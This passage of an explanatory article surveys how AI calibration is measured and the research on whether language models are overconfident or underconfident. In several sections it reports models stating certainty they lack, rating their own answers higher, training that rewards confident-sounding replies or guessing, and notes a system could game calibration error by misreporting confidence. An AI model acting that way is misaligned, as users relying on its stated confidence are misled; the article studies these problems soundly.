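# How the choice of metric and scale decides whether AI systems look overconfident or underconfident

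## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to a set of answers matches how often those answers are right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses the usual example of weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. Likewise, if about seven in ten of the answers an AI system gives with 70% confidence are right, the system is calibrated at that level. If only four in ten are right, it is overconfident at that level, and if nine in ten are right, it is underconfident.

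Most current research on calibration concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM can produce a wrong answer in the same fluent prose as a right one, so users can't tell from an accuracy figure which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. Users can catch the errors of the model that has low confidence on the 10% it gets wrong, but not those of the model that is equally confident throughout. The paper also reviews the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds no calibration results in any of them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from researchers outside the companies, who each pick their own measure.

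### Confidence, accuracy and the signed gap

All the standard measures use two inputs for each answer: a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and a mark $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the average of the marks. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, a fraction $p$ of the answers with confidence $p$ are right.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer given at 70% confidence is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 70% was a mistake. Calibration is also separate from accuracy. A system that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

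The simplest summary is the signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{signed gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) borrowed this measure from psychology, where researchers have long used it on people. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and calls it the "calibration gap".

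### Where the confidence number comes from

An LLM doesn't come with a single confidence number, and researchers obtain one in several ways.

Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, which gives its *stated confidence*. ConfidenceBench, a test of 200 multiple-choice questions, requires the model to give a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 in the same response. The prompt explains that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip, and 25 a random guess among the four options. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses two prompts instead. The model answers the question first, then sees the question again with its answer and estimates how likely that answer is to be correct. Asking works on any model that takes text, including commercial ones whose internal workings outsiders can't see.

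*Token confidence* is calculated from the model's token probabilities. An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, took the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the position of the answer and rescaled them to sum to one. If the raw values were 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, they would sum to 0.80, and the confidence in A would be 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

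For longer answers, the usual approach is to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. An answer of three tokens at 0.9 each gets 0.9³, about 0.73. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the corresponding root (here the cube root, which gives back 0.9). A variant called P(True) avoids the problem. The researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of the token for "true". Steyvers and colleagues used this method for short trivia answers.

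A third source is *agreement among repeated answers*. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and measures confidence as the share of replies that match the most common one. If eight out of ten replies match, the confidence is 80%. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the intuition that confident models should give "stable answers across repeated generations". The weakness of this method is that a model can repeat the same mistake, so a wrong answer can also get a high confidence score.

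Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call these numbers "not interchangeable". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared them on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token confidence was the best calibrated, followed by agreement. Stated percentages were the worst, behind even verbal hedges such as "probably" that the researchers had converted into probabilities. But other studies have sometimes found stated confidence better calibrated than token confidence in models with instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 very hard science questions and found none of them reliable enough to use alone in deciding when a model should decline to answer. With so few questions,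 the differences between the three were within the margin of error.

*Answer confidence* is the probability that the answer given is right, while *event probability* is the probability that something happens, such as rain tomorrow. A 20% event probability of rain implies 80% confidence in the answer "no rain".

### A two-group example

A small constructed data set makes the measures concrete. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

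| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 350 | 70% | −10 points |
| 99% | 500 | 475 | 95% | +4 points |
| All (mean 79.5%) | 1,000 | 825 | 82.5% | −3 points |

Overall, the system is underconfident by 3 points, with a mean confidence of 79.5% and an accuracy of 82.5%. It is underconfident when it reports 60% and overconfident when it reports 99%, but the first error is larger in percentage points, so the system is underconfident on average. Both errors are unlikely to be due to chance, because with 500 answers in each group, the standard error of the observed accuracy is about 2 points in the 60% group and 1 point in the 99% group.

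A *reliability diagram* shows both errors at once. It plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Points above the diagonal indicate underconfidence, and points below it indicate overconfidence. In the two-group example, the group with 60% confidence and 70% accuracy is above the diagonal, and the group with 99% confidence and 95% accuracy is below it. A line through the two points is flatter than the diagonal.

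The idea is much older than LLMs. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) made the same comparison in a table of 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecast chance of rain was between 80% and 100%, it rained half the time.

### Expected calibration error

Real systems use many confidence values, often with only a few answers at each, so researchers sort answers into *bins*, ranges of confidence such as 60% to 70%, and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of the absolute gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

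$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. If each group in the example has its own bin, the ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 points.

Pavlovic gives a more complex example with nine answers, each with a different confidence. When the answers are sorted into five equal-width bins, two bins are empty. The other three hold two, four and three answers, with gaps of 4.5, 6.25 and 20 points, so the ECE is (2 × 4.5 + 4 × 6.25 + 3 × 20)/9, or about 10.4 points.

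The ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show the direction of the error. An ECE of 7 points could come entirely from overconfidence, entirely from underconfidence, or from a mixture, as in the two-group example. Michael and colleagues therefore report the signed gap as well. The ECE also depends on where the bins fall. If the example used a single bin, its opposite errors would partly cancel and the ECE would drop to 3 points.

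### Ranking and log-odds

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The two-group example has 825 right answers and 175 wrong ones, which make 144,375 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 475 × 150 = 71,250 pairs and the two tie in another 64,375, so the AUROC is (71,250 + 64,375/2)/144,375, or about 0.72.

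AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the system reported 61% wherever it now reports 99%, its AUROC would still be 0.72, but its calibration would be very different. Liu and colleagues therefore treat ranking and calibration as separate goals in improving confidence numbers. An AUROC, good or bad, can't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident.

The *log-odds* of a probability $p$ are the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small change in percentage points can mean a large change in the odds. Going from 56% to 60% raises the log-odds from 0.24 to 0.41, while going from 95% to 99%, also 4 points, raises them from 2.94 to 4.60, ten times as much. In log-odds, the example's 4-point error at the top is therefore larger than its 10-point error lower down.

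Another summary of calibration, the *calibration slope*, is based on log-odds. To calculate it, the analyst fits a logistic regression of the marks (right or wrong) on the log-odds of the confidences. A slope below 1 means that the confidences are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough.

### Scores and what makes them proper

The *Brier score* and *log loss* give each answer a penalty and average the penalties, with no bins. In both cases lower is better.

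$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2 \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

A right answer given with 60% confidence has a Brier penalty of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and a log loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Over all 1,000 answers in the example, the Brier score is 0.135 and the log loss is 0.436. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as those used now.) The two scores differ most on confident errors, because the Brier penalty for one answer cannot exceed 1, while log loss grows without limit as the confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%.

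Brier wanted a score that forecasters couldn't game. A forecaster who knows the formula may be tempted to announce something other than what he expects, because it will score better, and Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system". A *proper scoring rule* removes the temptation. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write $S(P,Q)$ for the score that a forecaster can expect if she reports the probabilities $P$ while her real belief is $Q$. The rule is proper if

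$$S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q)$$

for all $P$ and $Q$, so that no report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The inequality treats scores as rewards, and for penalties such as the Brier score it runs the other way.

Suppose the chance that an answer is right really is 70%, and the confidence on the record is $r$. The expected Brier penalty is

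$$0.7(1-r)^2 + 0.3r^2 = 0.21 + (r-0.7)^2$$

which is smallest at $r$ = 0.7. The honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, a report of 60% has 0.22, and a report of 99% has 0.29. Log loss has its minimum in the same place, but the price of exaggeration is steeper: the expected penalty goes from 0.61 for the honest report to 1.39 for 99%. Both rules are strictly proper. They agree on the best report and disagree about how bad the others are. The same property makes such rules useful for training as well as for evaluation, as *AlphaBet* (2026), on LLMs that forecast events, points out.

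Many reasonable-looking formulas fail the test. One is the unsquared distance between confidence and outcome. Its expected value in the same case is 0.7(1 − $r$) + 0.3$r$ = 0.7 − 0.4$r$, which keeps falling as $r$ rises, so the best report is 100%. A system tuned to this formula would claim certainty on every answer with better than even odds of being right. Gneiting and Raftery show the equivalent for the "linear score", which rewards a forecaster in proportion to the probability she placed on what happened. They reject it despite its "intuitive appeal".

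A system can also lower its ECE by misreporting its confidence. If the system in the two-group example gave all 1,000 answers a confidence of 82.5%, its overall accuracy, its ECE would fall from 7 points to zero, and its signed gap would also be zero. But its confidences would no longer carry any information about which answers to trust, so the AUROC would drop to 0.5 and the Brier score would worsen from 0.135 to 0.144.

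But a proper score doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, and it mixes calibration with how much the system knows. In the formula above, the 0.21 term remains even with perfectly honest reporting, because the outcome is uncertain, and only the squared term comes from miscalibration. In the two-group example, the squared terms account for about 0.006 of the total of 0.135. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score among the models, at 0.103, although Gemini was right more often (83% against 76%) and Claude had the lower ECE (6.9 points against 8.6).

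### Three views of AI systems

Researchers who apply these measures to AI systems disagree about whether the systems are overconfident or underconfident. One view is that they are overconfident. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Another view is that AI systems, or at least the better ones, are underconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 stated less confidence than its accuracy warranted on all four of their question types. A third view is that there is no general answer because the result depends on the test and the measure. The results from Michael and colleagues also support this view, since the same models were underconfident on the easiest question sets.

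Some of the disagreement is about the models and the questions. A good deal of it comes from choices that the researcher makes in the analysis:

- What the confidence number refers to: a stated percentage, a token probability or agreement among answers, and the chance of an event or the chance that an answer is right.
- How to group the answers before comparing confidence with accuracy.
- Whether to measure the gap in percentage points or in log-odds.
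- How heavily to count answers that are confident and wrong.
- What to do about *abstention*, when the system declines a question or replies "I don't know". *Coverage* is the share of questions it does answer, and it can change the verdict: if the system in the two-group example declined everything it now answers at 60%, only the overconfident half would remain.

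## The case that AI systems are overconfident

Researchers who believe AI systems are overconfident look mainly at answers given with high confidence. They argue that when a model reports 90% or 99% confidence, it is wrong far more often than one time in ten or one in a hundred, and that users are least likely to check these answers. They have found gaps of tens of percentage points between confidence and accuracy in numerical estimates and factual questions, and smaller gaps in forecasts. Their explanation is that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant rewards answers that sound sure.

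### Ranges that miss the answer

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models for ranges instead of single answers. Their benchmark, FermiEval, consists of rough estimation problems, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The model answers each of 500 test questions with a lower and an upper power of ten, and the prompt specifies whether it should be 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% sure that the answer lies between them. If the 90% ranges contain the answer less than 90% of the time, they are too narrow and the model is overconfident.

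The main models were small and cheap, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and on average their 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained it 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. Asking for more certainty hardly changed how often the ranges contained the answer, so the gap between stated and actual coverage grew from 27 points at the 90% level to 35 at the 99% level. Rounding to whole powers of ten can't explain the shortfall, because a well-calibrated range of whole powers would contain the answer at least as often as stated, and usually more often.

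Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel", in which a model behaves as if it had access to only some of the answers it considers possible and treated them as the full set. If those answers hold a share $\beta$ of the probability, a range with stated confidence $c$ contains the correct answer with probability $\beta c$, which can never exceed $\beta$. With $\beta$ = 0.65, the predicted rates at the three levels are 59%, 62% and 64%, close to GPT-4o-mini's observed rates. The idea is still a hypothesis, and its main support is the flat pattern it was proposed to explain.

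The researchers also used the Winkler score, a proper scoring rule for ranges. Lower scores are better. The score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing, and the penalty rises with the stated confidence. At the 99% level, missing by one power of ten adds 200 points, while widening the range by one power of ten adds 1 point. The researchers then applied *conformal prediction*, widening every range by a fixed amount that they chose on separate questions so that the ranges would contain the answer as often as stated. This improved GPT-4o-mini's score at the 99% level from 238 to 109. Widening would have worsened the score if the ranges had already been wide enough.

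How overconfident GPT-4o-mini looks depends on where its ranges come from. When Epstein and colleagues built the ranges from the model's token probabilities, the 90% ranges contained the answer 85% of the time, and the 99% ranges contained it 90% of the time. Most of the gap between stated confidence and actual coverage disappeared, although the Winkler score at the 90% level got worse, from 28 to 33.

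### Confident errors on hard questions

In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,064 short-answer questions about local knowledge, such as customs, history and idioms. Native speakers wrote the questions in 11 languages from local sources. For the calibration test, each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. The prompt instructed the model to recognize its blind spots and not to overstate its knowledge. Even so, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE), computed with ten bins, ranged from 34 points for GPT-5.2 to 68 for Qwen3-Next.

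The ECE has no sign, but a large enough value can still show whether a model is mostly overconfident or mostly underconfident. Qwen3-Next answered 25% of the questions correctly in the main test. If it did about as well in the calibration test, it could have understated its accuracy by at most 25 points, so most of its 68-point error would be overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 39 points are harder to interpret. It answered 68% of the questions correctly in the main test, and a model with that accuracy can overstate it by at most 32 points. Either Gemini did worse in the calibration test, which used a different prompt, or some of its error was underconfidence.

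Unreliable answer keys can make a model look overconfident because they mark some of its correct answers wrong. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a program can check them. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked models to fill gaps in equational proofs and report their confidence. They found miscalibration in many models, with "especially pronounced overconfidence".

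Some researchers judge a model's confidence by its wording instead of by numbers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models from 2024 to include phrases such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" in their answers to 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. When the wording was strongly certain, GPT-4o was wrong 15% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 39% and Llama 3.1 8B 49%. The two Llama models were about equally accurate whether they hedged or not. A phrase has no exact probability, so it is debatable whether a 15% error rate makes "I am sure" overconfident, but it is hard to argue that a 49% error rate does not.

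### Forecasts

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, asked seven models for event probabilities on 1,614 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and Polymarket, a prediction market. The questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models' ECE ranged from 10 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 16 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 5.5 for the average human forecast. Dai and colleagues interpret the models' reliability diagrams as showing overconfidence and cite earlier studies that found the same, including KalshiBench, a test based on another prediction market.

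The models' Brier scores, from 0.146 to 0.185, were also poor. Only 17% of the questions resolved "yes", so a forecaster who said 17% every time would have scored 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141, better than all seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 did tend to give higher probabilities to the questions that resolved "yes" (its AUROC was 0.72), but those probabilities were poorly calibrated.

To correct the forecasts, the researchers trained a small language model, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, which takes the question and the original forecast as input. It outputs a curve over the probabilities the event might have, made up of five Beta distributions (a standard family of curves between 0 and 1). The curve's average is the corrected forecast, and its spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

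Part of the training penalizes the log loss of the curve's average. This penalty can't train the model to produce the right spread, because curves with the same average have the same log loss, however wide they are. The training therefore also rewards curves that resemble the distribution of human forecasts on the same question. With the calibrator, Claude Sonnet 4's ECE fell from 10.4 to 2.7 points and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125.

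The improvement on both measures confirms that the original forecasts were miscalibrated, but it doesn't show in which direction. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance to events that happen 20% of the time. Its points in the reliability diagram lie below the diagonal, which looks like overconfidence. But the same forecasts give "no" a 60% chance, and "no" is right 80% of the time, so the model is underconfident in its answers. When 83% of questions resolve "no", a general lean towards "yes" can produce this pattern.

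### Models and their own answers

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either the user's turn or the model's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They tested six models with downloadable weights, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects.

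All six models gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own. Confidence rose by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal labels from "very low" to "very high". The ECE rose by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively, and the Brier score also got worse. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with confidence rising by 8 to 22 points, but its Brier score got clearly worse only with the verbal labels.

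The researchers asked about each of the four options separately. Exactly one option is right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%, which can be checked without bins. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. Average confidence per option was therefore 50% to 79%, compared with an accuracy of 25%, a signed gap of about 25 to 54 points. When the options came from the user, the totals were lower but still above 100%, at 135% to 243%.

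The main test exaggerates the practical importance of the effect because three in four of the "own" answers are wrong options that the researchers wrote into the model's turn. On such a set, almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration. The results on questions without listed options are better evidence. On school mathematics, common misconceptions and an open-ended version of MMLU, average confidence was still 8 to 20 points higher for the model's own answers, and the ECE was 6 to 18 points higher. As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for a confidence.

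### Explanations from training

The same paper has some of the best evidence that training is involved, because it compares the six assistants with their base models, the text predictors they were trained from. On MMLU, the base models' token confidence had an ECE of 4 to 10 points. The assistants, in their normal chat format, were more accurate but had an ECE of 11 to 42 points. The worst, Gemma 3 4B, was right 58% of the time and had an ECE of 42 points, about what it would get with 100% confidence in every answer. The ECE rose by 16 points on average, with the chat format accounting for only about 3 of them and training for the rest.

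One possible cause of overconfidence is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the LLM learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct. An LLM trained on such rewards learns to express more confidence than its accuracy supports.

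Preference training can also distort token probabilities by concentrating them on the preferred answer and neglecting others that may be correct. Xiao and colleagues (2025), whose work the paper also summarizes, call this "preference collapse". Suppose people prefer answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and each preferred answer earns one point. As with the "linear score", the expected reward is highest at the extreme, when the model always gives A, so its probabilities no longer reflect the 60/40 split. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which limits the collapse.

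Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucinations on grading that rewards guessing. Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points more on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. This argument explains why models guess, which affects hallucination rates. It explains high stated confidence less well, because a model could guess and still report 20% confidence.

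None of these explanations is complete. The comparison between base models and assistants combines all the training after the first stage, so it can't separate the effects of preferences from those of grading. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to state a percentage, the ECE was 17 to 52 points for the base models and 41 to 71 points for the assistants. Later training seems to make stated confidence worse, but it was already poor in the base models.

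### Figures for current models

Most of these numbers concern older models. FermiEval's main results and the study of wording cover small models or models from 2024, and the strongest forecaster that Dai and colleagues tested was Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are newer but still predate the models of autumn 2026.

In the system card published with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This supports the view that AI systems are overconfident, but it isn't a calibration figure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. The newer model is therefore more willing to answer, which could be true with or without overconfidence.

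The best-known public calibration figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. Scale AI, one of its makers, asks models for their confidence and reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This resembles the ECE, but it squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root of the result, so large gaps count for more. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's results from August 2025 for five models without image input, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. These models answered 4% to 15% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors of 78 to 84 points. According to *AI Safety Newsletter #66* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the exam's other maker, CAIS uses miscalibration on the exam as the test of overconfidence in its index of risky model behavior.

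When a model answers very few questions correctly, it is safe to treat miscalibration as overconfidence, because the model's confidence can't be far below its accuracy. This becomes less safe as models answer more questions correctly.

### Measures, formats and difficulty

| Study | What the model gives | Measures behind the verdict | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | A range at a set confidence | Share of ranges containing the answer; Winkler score | Rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities |
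| Chen and colleagues | A short answer and a percentage | Accuracy above 90% confidence; ECE | Hard; models were 25% to 68% right |
| Arkoudas and Batzoglou | A step in a proof and a confidence | Gaps within bins; ECE | Formal reasoning |
| Rathi and colleagues | An option and a phrase | Error rate of strongly worded answers | Moderate; GPT-4o was 76% to 81% right |
| Dai and colleagues | An event probability | Reliability diagram for direction; ECE and Brier score for size | Future events, 83% "no" |
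| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Confidence in a given answer | Average confidence, ECE and Brier score | 25% right by design in the main test |

FermiEval and the own-answer effect have the broadest support, because in each case a proper score agrees with a simpler measure. MSQA's two figures are less independent than they look, because both come from the same comparison of accuracy and confidence within bins.

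Difficulty matters because of how researchers choose questions. MSQA tested draft questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, then reviewed those the models usually got right and sometimes revised or replaced them. Such screening lowers accuracy at every level of confidence. In the two-group example, removing 40% of the right answers from each group would leave 670 answers. Accuracy would fall from 82.5% to 73.9%, but mean confidence would fall only from 79.5% to 78%. The system would go from 3 points underconfident to 4 points overconfident without changing how it answers or the confidence it reports.

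Larger gaps are harder to explain by selection alone. The screening would have to remove eight of every nine right answers to bring a calibrated group of answers at 90% confidence down to 50% accuracy. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain MSQA's result, but it could easily decide whether a system looks overconfident when the gap is smaller, as with the 88% confidence and 79% accuracy that Michael and colleagues found.

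A model that looks overconfident on hard questions can look underconfident on easy ones. Scale AI tested some OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, using the same procedure as for Humanity's Last Exam. One of them, o3, was right 96.7% of the time with an average confidence of 84%, so it was underconfident by about 13 points. An index that treats all miscalibration as overconfidence would still count o3's calibration error of 24 points as a sign of overconfidence.

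## The case that AI systems are underconfident

Researchers who believe AI systems are underconfident rely mainly on evidence from forecasting. They argue that a language model often researches a future event well, then reports a probability too close to 50%. Models can also understate their accuracy on easy tests, and some token probabilities are too low, but researchers can check forecasts directly by moving the probabilities further from 50% and seeing whether the score improves.

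### Extremizing the AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that AI systems are underconfident. It describes a forecasting system that Bridgewater AIA Labs built around OpenAI's o3. Ten copies of the model search the news independently, and each estimates the probability of the same event. A supervising model then looks into their disagreements, and a statistical correction adjusts the result.

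The researchers included the correction because they think language models "hedge too much and are too cautious". They say a model might report 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. They also give examples of o3 hedging in its written reasoning. One question was whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later, which he did. The model's reasoning cited the record's 14-year history and put its chance of surviving any given week above 99%, but the model then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge" against unknowns.

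Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences causes the hedging, but they don't test this, and other researchers blame the same training for overconfidence. Changing the prompt did little to help, so they changed the numbers instead, using a method called *extremizing*. It has three steps:

1. Convert the forecast to log-odds. For 60%, this gives ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.
2. Multiply by a fixed number $d$ greater than 1. With $d$ = √3, or about 1.73, the result is 0.702.
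3. Convert back to a probability, here 67%.

The three steps are equivalent to a single formula:

$$p' = \frac{p^d}{p^d + (1-p)^d}$$

With the same multiplier, 70% becomes 81%, 85% becomes 95% and 40% becomes 33%, while 50% does not change. Extremizing a single number in this way is a special case of *Platt scaling*, which can also add a constant to the log-odds to shift every forecast towards "yes" or "no".

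The test used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of yes-or-no questions about future events. Extremizing lowered the Brier score of the ten-run average from 0.1140 to 0.1076. On the same questions, the median forecasts of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.1110, so extremizing moved the AI forecasts from slightly worse than the human ones to slightly better. The multiplier came from earlier work by Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), so it was not tuned to these questions.

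The improvement is good evidence that the averaged forecasts were underconfident. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so shifting calibrated forecasts would have worsened their expected score.

Extremizing could also produce some improvement if a general lean towards "yes" made forecasts too high. It would improve forecasts below 50% by lowering them, but worsen those above 50% by raising them. Alur and colleagues found the largest improvement among forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%, which fits underconfidence on both sides of 50%.

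A better average score still doesn't mean that every forecast was timid. In the two-group example, the same multiplier moves 60% to 67%, closer to the group's 70% accuracy, but it also moves 99% to 99.97%, further from that group's 95%. The Brier score improves from 0.135 to 0.130 because the first change matters more. (Log loss gets worse, from 0.436 to 0.506.)

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes similar caution on Prophet Arena, another forecasting benchmark. On prediction-market questions that resolved "yes", most models gave lower probabilities than the market did, even though the prompt included market data. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a near-certain probability, even when the market did. This evidence is weaker because it covers only events that happened, where the higher forecast always looks better and a lean towards "no" looks the same as caution.

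### The New York turnout forecast

Evidence also comes from the reasoning that models write before they give a probability. In FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, expert human forecasters audited 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6.

In October 2025, one question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York City's mayoral election. Claude found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million ballots and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many as primaries. It multiplied the two to get 1.34 million, but then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of 25%. Over 2 million people voted in the election.

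Claude's estimate was only 3% above the threshold, so its calculation didn't justify high confidence. But the calculation supported a probability somewhat above 50%, and Claude gave no comparable reason for going as low as 25%.

The audit found the same pattern in other forecasts. Claude gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution by the end of the year without a US veto. Its reasoning had identified the likely route, a US resolution endorsing the American peace plan, and the Council adopted such a resolution on November 17. Claude also gave a 10% chance that the US or Venezuela would confirm direct contact between their governments, after noting that escalation creates pressure for diplomacy. President Trump called Nicolás Maduro on November 21.

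These cases can't show how common the problem is. Even when a model is well calibrated, events it gives a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and a search through its worst forecasts will find them. The audit also found a mistake in the other direction: Claude gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8% by the end of the year, and it fell by about 5%. FutureSearch found the pattern specifically in Opus 4.6 and could not rule it out in agents based on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

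The turnout forecast also differs from the hedging that Alur and colleagues describe. It gave "no" a 75% chance, so it was wrong and fairly confident. Extremizing would have moved the chance of "yes" from 25% to 13% and raised the Brier penalty from 0.56 to 0.76. It would also have made the Security Council and Venezuela forecasts worse. In all three cases, Claude had too little confidence in its own reasoning and was too sure that nothing would happen, which multiplying log-odds can't correct.

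### Why an average can be too timid

The main objection to the AIA result is that the extremized forecast was an average of ten forecasts. An average can be underconfident even when every forecast in it is calibrated.

Suppose two forecasters predict events that happen half the time. Each sees a separate clue that points to the right outcome 80% of the time, and the clues err independently. Each forecaster therefore says 80% or 20%, and each is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is also 80%. But two independent clues now point the same way, and the event happens with probability

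$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = 94\%$$

The average is too low because neither forecaster has taken the other's clue into account. Doubling its log-odds gives exactly 94%. The Brier scores show the difference between correcting the average and correcting one forecaster:

| Forecast | As given | Log-odds doubled |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| Average of the two | 0.131 | 0.118 |

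Extremizing improves the average and harms the individual forecasts, which were right to begin with.

The same thing happens in general. If a forecast $p_i$ is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome $y$ equals its own variance. Regressing outcomes on the average forecast $\bar p$ therefore gives a slope of

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\bar p, y)}{\text{Var}(\bar p)} = \frac{\text{mean of } \text{Var}(p_i)}{\text{Var}(\bar p)} \ge 1$$

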